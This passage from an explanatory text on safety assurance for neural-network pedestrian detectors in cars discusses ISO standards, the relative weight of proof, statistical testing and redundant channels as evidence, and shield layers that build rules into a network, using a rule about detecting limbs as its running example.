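The amount of evidence a goal needs should depend on the consequences of failure. *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* (2021) applies this principle to traffic signs. It rates each possible confusion by how similar the two signs are and how serious the mistake would be, and requires stronger evidence against the riskier ones. For the limb rule, this would mean spending most of the effort on checking for overlooked people and less on mannequins.

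### What the standards ask for

The functional safety standard ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Its verification methods include inspection, testing and formal proof. Schwalbe thinks many of these methods still apply to neural networks, especially to the code that runs them, but are less effective for the trained model. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Schwalbe reads IEC 61508 as recommending against any use of AI in safety-critical functions.

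ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, for instance when a detector works as designed but misses a person against low sun. Schwalbe examined the 2019 draft and found that it wasn't specific to any technology and didn't cover the particular problems of neural networks. ISO published the full standard in 2022.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in cars. It is a publicly available specification, not a full standard, and Germany's standards body lists the first edition, from December 2024, as current. According to the scope statement in SIS's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025), the identical Swedish edition, the document describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It covers machine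 learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a report on design assurance for neural networks in 2020. Schwalbe and six co-authors listed it among documents that collect good practice but do not address the specific limitations of neural networks in detail.

As described, these documents call for a convincing argument but don't prescribe a technology. A manufacturer may include concept readouts from a network's inner layers in that argument, but doesn't have to. An assessor may be equally satisfied with labelled tests and a second sensor.

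### Proof, statistics or architecture

Since the standards leave the choice of evidence open, researchers can and do disagree about which kind should carry the most weight.

The argument for proof is that testing on samples leaves cases out. No set of photographs contains every coat and every angle of the sun, and random tests tend to miss deliberate attacks. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 scenes without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million. In their survey of safety methods, reprinted in the thesis, Schwalbe and Schels say that ways of looking inside a model "with provable guarantees" are still needed.

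Zhao and colleagues prefer to state safety as a probability. In their view, verification methods can support low-level claims, such as a network's stability under small changes to a given image, but not the claim that a whole system is safe. Proofs contribute to the prior confidence, and failure-free operation then raises it. While evidence is limited, they describe operating the system under restrictions that are relaxed as confidence grows. Engineers introduce many machines this way, but for self-driving cars it means gathering part of the evidence in traffic, where pedestrians share the risk without having agreed to it.

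A good second channel could reduce that risk, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard scene is likely to make both channels fail at once. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person 1 time in a million. If half of each detector's misses are shared, that rises to 1 in 2,000. A readout from a detector's own inner layers is especially likely to share the detector's misses.

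Others would rather build requirements into the system than check for them later. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems on reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Its scale for assurances runs from networks trained without any requirements, which need external validation, to networks whose architecture guarantees the requirement. In between are networks that training has encouraged but not guaranteed to follow a rule, and *shield layers*, which give every forbidden output a probability of zero. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a related shield for controllers, which either replaces an unsafe action or removes unsafe actions from the options before the network chooses.

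Chiatti and colleagues present a range of options and don't claim that the far end is always best. They say that a central open problem is the limits of such assurances and the difficulty of scaling them up, and they concede that their treatment is only qualitative. They also point out that when a network has physical laws built in, the guarantee depends on the assumed structure being correct. A network designed to conserve energy will mispredict a pendulum slowed by friction. A built-in rule about limbs has the same weakness when mannequins are present.

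The limb rule is easy to build in. An engineer can replace the detector's person score at each pixel with

person′(p) = max(person(p), bodypart(p))

If the body-part readout exceeds the threshold, the new person score does too. The rule therefore holds for every possible image without a verification program, and the second term of the bound is zero. The torso-bound detector, whose later layers ignored the arm, would now report the pedestrian behind the parked car. The mirror-prone detector would report a person at every wing mirror that its readout misclassifies as an arm, and there would be no disagreement between the readout and the score to reveal the error. The first term is unchanged, so the engineer still has to collect about 3,000 independent scenes with visible limbs and measure how often the readout misses them.
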